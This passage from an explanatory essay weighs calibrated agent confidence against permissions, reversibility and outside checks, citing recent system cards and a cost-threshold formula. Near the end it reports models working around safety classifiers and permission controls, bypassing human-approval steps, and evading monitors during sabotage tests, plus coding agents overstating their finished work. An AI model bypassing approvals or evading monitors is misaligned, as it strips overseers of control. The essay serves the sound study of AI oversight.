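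The survey's list stops at GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two system cards from September 2026 give some idea of whether practice has changed. The overview of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra makes seven main points, covering subjects such as cybersecurity, jailbreaks and monitoring, but none is about calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no calibration section in its table of contents. Either card could still include a calibration figure in its details, but neither presents calibration as a main result.

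Anthropic publishes a related measure, a test of factual knowledge in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p-1$ on average, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and got about the same net score. If the two models were otherwise equally accurate, Mythos 5.1's additional answers were right about half the time.

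Such a result reflects confidence at a single threshold and doesn't show whether answers given as "95% sure" are right 95% of the time. The test also involves no distracting text or irreversible actions.

Outside testers fill part of the gap. Scale Labs, for example, publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's prompt asks for a confidence with each answer, so developers who run the exam with it already have the data to publish a calibration error themselves. Anthropic's card has a section on the exam. But a calibration result on exam questions is a poor substitute for one on agents' actions under load.

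### Should permissions and outside checks carry the weight instead?

There is a good case for relying less on an agent's confidence and more on external limits, such as permissions. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however confident it is. This remains true when the workload changes or an attacker interferes, conditions under which the guarantees of multicalibration and conformal prediction fail. When a mistake could cost a million dollars, the tolerable error is too small to test in practice, so calibration alone can't justify letting an agent act.

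Backups, spending limits and independent tests also make calibration less critical. If a check catches a share $d$ of wrong actions before they do harm, the threshold becomes

$$1 - \frac{c}{(1-d)L}$$

If an error costs \$1,000 and asking a question costs \$50, an agent needs at least 95% confidence to act without asking. A check that catches 80% of errors lowers that threshold to 75% and raises the tolerance for overconfidence from 5 percentage points to 25. Limiting the possible loss to \$200 has the same effect. If undoing a mistake costs less than asking a question, the agent can act at any confidence.

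Developers already rely on such measures. For its internal use of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, restricted access to the model's parameters, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

Hu and colleagues object that outside filters only move the calibration problem elsewhere, because a hallucination detector or a safety filter has to be calibrated too. This is true of filters that estimate a probability, but not of a spending limit or a missing permission, which estimate nothing. The objection also applies to a check's catch rate, which may be lower under load. A reviewing model that reads the same false passage as the agent may make the same mistake, so a check that catches 80% of errors on clean tasks could catch far fewer.

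Hard limits can also fail. Anthropic's monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls to finish a user's task. In simulated tests, it was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

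Limits strict enough to prevent every serious mistake also prevent much of an agent's useful work. Many actions fall between those that are harmless and those that no agent should take alone, and people don't have time to review them all. Safe deployment should therefore rely mainly on permissions and reversibility where a mistake would do severe harm, and use calibrated confidence to choose which other actions people review.

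The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested are too overconfident even for this smaller role. With a check that catches 80% of errors, the \$1,000 example allows 25 points of overconfidence, but those agents' forecasts for finished work were 34 to 55 points too high.
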